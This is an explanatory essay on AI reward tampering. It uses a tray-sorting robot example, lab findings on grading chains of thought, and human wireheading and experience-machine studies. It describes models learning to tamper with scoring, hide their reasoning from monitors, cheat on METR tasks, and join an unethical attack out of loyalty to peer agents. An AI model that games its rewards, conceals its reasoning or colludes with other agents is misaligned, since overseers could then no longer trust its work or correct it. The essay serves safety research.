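OpenAI included this practice in guidelines for reinforcement learning published in September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines recommend not showing a model's reasoning to automated graders, because models may otherwise learn to evade the monitors that read it.

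The tray-sorting robot illustrates the feedback path that this closes. Suppose the robot writes down its reasoning before each shift. A grader gives the robot 1 point for every sorted tray in the camera picture. If the grader can read the reasoning, it also subtracts 60 points for any mention of faking the picture.

| What the robot does and writes | Score if the grader reads the reasoning | Score if it sees only the picture |
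|---|---|---|
| Sorts trays and writes that it will | 10 | 10 |
| Fakes the picture and writes that it will | 40 − 60 = −20 | 40 |
| Fakes the picture and writes that it will sort trays | 40 | 40 |

If the grader reads the reasoning, the robot earns 60 points more by faking the picture secretly than by faking it openly, so training favours concealment. If the grader sees only the picture, the robot still gains by faking it but earns nothing extra by disguising its reasoning. A separate monitor can then read the reasoning, and engineers can repair the camera. In 2025, METR similarly suggested using a monitor to find flaws in the scorer and fixing them instead of punishing the model.

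Hiding the reasoning from the grader preserves evidence about tampering but doesn't change the incentive to tamper. The reasoning no longer affects the grade directly, but it still does through the actions it leads to, so training will strengthen any way of thinking that produces successful cheating. The guidelines also recommend that graders penalise attempts to exploit a test, so a model may still learn to cheat in ways that a grader can't recognise from its actions.

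OpenAI presents the guidelines as goals it is working towards. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls the structured safety arguments that include them an "aspirational north star". OpenAI has also accidentally broken its own rule by grading models' chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning. Its post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear sign that the lapses made the models' reasoning less useful to monitors, but OpenAI could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with that analysis and notes that Anthropic had made the same mistake in some of its training.

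OpenAI now tests how well monitors can detect misconduct during training as well as before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 2026) reports that OpenAI has also found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an agreement under which Apollo Research will assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded models for working against their developers' intentions, and publish a report. This may soon give outside researchers better evidence about the training itself.

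### Brain stimulation in rats and patients

James Olds and Peter Milner reported the original wireheading experiment in *Positive Reinforcement Produced by Electrical Stimulation of Septal Area and Other Regions of Rat Brain* (1954). Rats with electrodes in the septal area, a region deep in the front of the brain, spent most of their time pressing a bar that switched on the current, and largely stopped when the experimenters turned it off. Routtenberg and Lindy (1965) gave rats one hour a day in which they could press one bar for food or another for current. Some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus, a region that helps regulate hunger, chose the current so consistently that they starved.

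A rat with an electrode in its brain presses the bar because pressing has worked before, not because it knows about the electrode. It therefore resembles a trained policy more than a planner that works out how to control its reward. The experimenters also put the bar within reach, much as programmers put an opportunity to tamper into a small simulated world.

Patients can understand what a self-stimulation device does. *Compulsive Thalamic Self-Stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a woman with an electrode implanted to relieve chronic pain. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to it, then soon demanded it back. When she asked for their help, she was judging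 her future behaviour by her values at the time, as a change-considering agent would, but she soon stopped acting on those values.

It is not clear how much pleasure such patients feel. The psychiatrist Robert Heath reported in 1963 that the button one man pressed most often made him feel he was about to recall a memory, although other buttons felt better. The neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Morten Kringelbach have argued that some of these electrodes may cause a strong urge to press again without much enjoyment. If so, the patients were not simply maximising a pleasant reward, and they resemble a reward-maximising planner less closely than the name suggests.

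### Would people refuse the wire?

In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes compares people with observation-utility agents, relying on the claim that plenty of people would choose not to wirehead. A person considering a wireheading electrode judges the plan by what they care about now, such as their children or their work, and may find it repellent even if they expect to enjoy the result.

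The nearest survey evidence concerns a thought experiment in the philosopher Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. Nozick expected people to refuse to plug in because they want to do things, not just have the experience of doing them. Dan Weijers, in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (2014), found that 84 per cent of participants said they would refuse. Some of them ignored the scenario's assumptions, giving reasons such as a fear that the machine would break down.

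Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's question in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010). He asked students to imagine that they were already in Nozick's experience machine and could either stay or return to reality. When told only that their real lives were quite different, 46 per cent chose to stay. The share was 50 per cent when they were told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 87 per cent when they were told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security prison. De Brigard concluded that people who refuse Nozick's machine may prefer the life they have, and that contact with reality may matter less to them than Nozick thought.

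These results count against the idea that people firmly value reality for its own sake, but they are weaker evidence against Byrnes's claim. Someone who chooses to stay may also be judging by their present values, if they care more about the friends and projects they already know than about a stranger's life in Monaco. An observation-utility agent can value anything, including its own experiences. To test Byrnes's claim directly, a survey would have to separate what people value now from the satisfaction they expect to feel after the change.

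Nozick's machine also differs from a wire in that it replaces a person's observations, like Ring and Orseau's delusion box, whereas a wire produces reward directly. A pill may be closer to the wire. Hindriks and Douven, in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* (2018), found that 29 per cent of participants would use the machine but 53 per cent would take a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. Many people would still refuse, which is enough for Byrnes's argument, but refusal is far from universal and depends on how the experiences are produced.

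Survey participants also answer without having felt the current. If a person tries it once, their brain may learn from the experience, and they may judge the second press by different values than the first. An agent that keeps learning therefore needs more protection than a rule for judging plans can provide. People have nothing like the filter that Opryshko and colleagues built to reject harmful experiences, so their best protection may be to avoid the first press.

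### Pride and an imagined judge

Byrnes illustrates the parallel between pride and approval direction with an imagined man, Alex, who is proud of his honesty and greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest would impress Hugh later. But as Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh hearing about it now and being appalled, so the plan seems bad to him. Hugh's imagined reaction corresponds to the rating in the tray example, which the supervisor gives before the shift, after hearing the whole plan.

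Byrnes attributes this to "Approval Reward", a hypothesised part of the brain's inborn reward system that makes people feel good when they see themselves as having traits that someone they admire would like. The admired person need not be present or even real, and could be a religious figure or a cartoon character. On his account, Alex might still deceive Hugh if other motives were stronger than pride.

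In the discussion under the post, a reader objected that imagined approval has nothing to correct it. If Alex gradually comes to imagine Hugh as more tolerant of small lies, the real Hugh may never find out, and an imaginary Hugh can't object. Alex also has a reason to let this happen, since he would feel proud more often if he imagined a more lenient Hugh. The learned overseer of an approval-directed agent has a similar weakness, but engineers can at least compare its ratings with those of a real person. If Alex relied on the real Hugh's reactions to keep his idea of Hugh accurate, he could influence those reactions, and the hard problem of wireheading would return.

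The same reader thought that people who work on difficult questions mostly want the approval of other living people. Byrnes replied that he has little interest in what people mostly do. If a few people sometimes act on their self-image, even when they are sure nobody will find out or when the people they care about most will despise them for it, then brains can work this way, and researchers can try to learn how. He also pointed out that an admired figure need not understand a person's work. A physicist might try to live up to the example of Jesus, who could not have evaluated string theory. An overseer's ignorance is therefore less of a problem for general conduct such as honesty, but admiration of this kind doesn't help an agent decide which technical idea is worth pursuing.

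Another objection is that human restraint may depend on human limits. The reader suggested that some people may do more good than harm partly because they are not intelligent enough to do otherwise. Developers could not rely on the same limit in an AI, the reader argued, because somebody would copy the design and remove it. Another reader suggested that the important limits are having one body and growing up among people of similar ability, where actions have lasting consequences. Honesty would then be partly prudent, since Hugh might become an enemy if he discovered the trick. An agent that was sure it could deceive everyone would lose that reason for honesty. Byrnes accepts that the comparison with humans needs many qualifications, but he thinks it is enough that some people improve the world, because designers would not have to reproduce the full range of human character.

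It also matters whose approval an agent learns to care about. One reader worried that an AI might seek approval from its own copies instead of from people. The Hugging Face agents give some reason to take this seriously. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents realised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined partly because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". The investigators did not establish that the agents wanted one another's approval, and an inclination to cooperate could have produced the same behaviour.

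METR tested people and models on similar tasks. It paid people more for better scores, so they too could have gained by cheating, but METR knows of only one person who cheated the way the models did. This is better evidence of restraint than answers about an imaginary machine. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them. METR suspects that people might have behaved more like the models if only the cleverer methods had been available.
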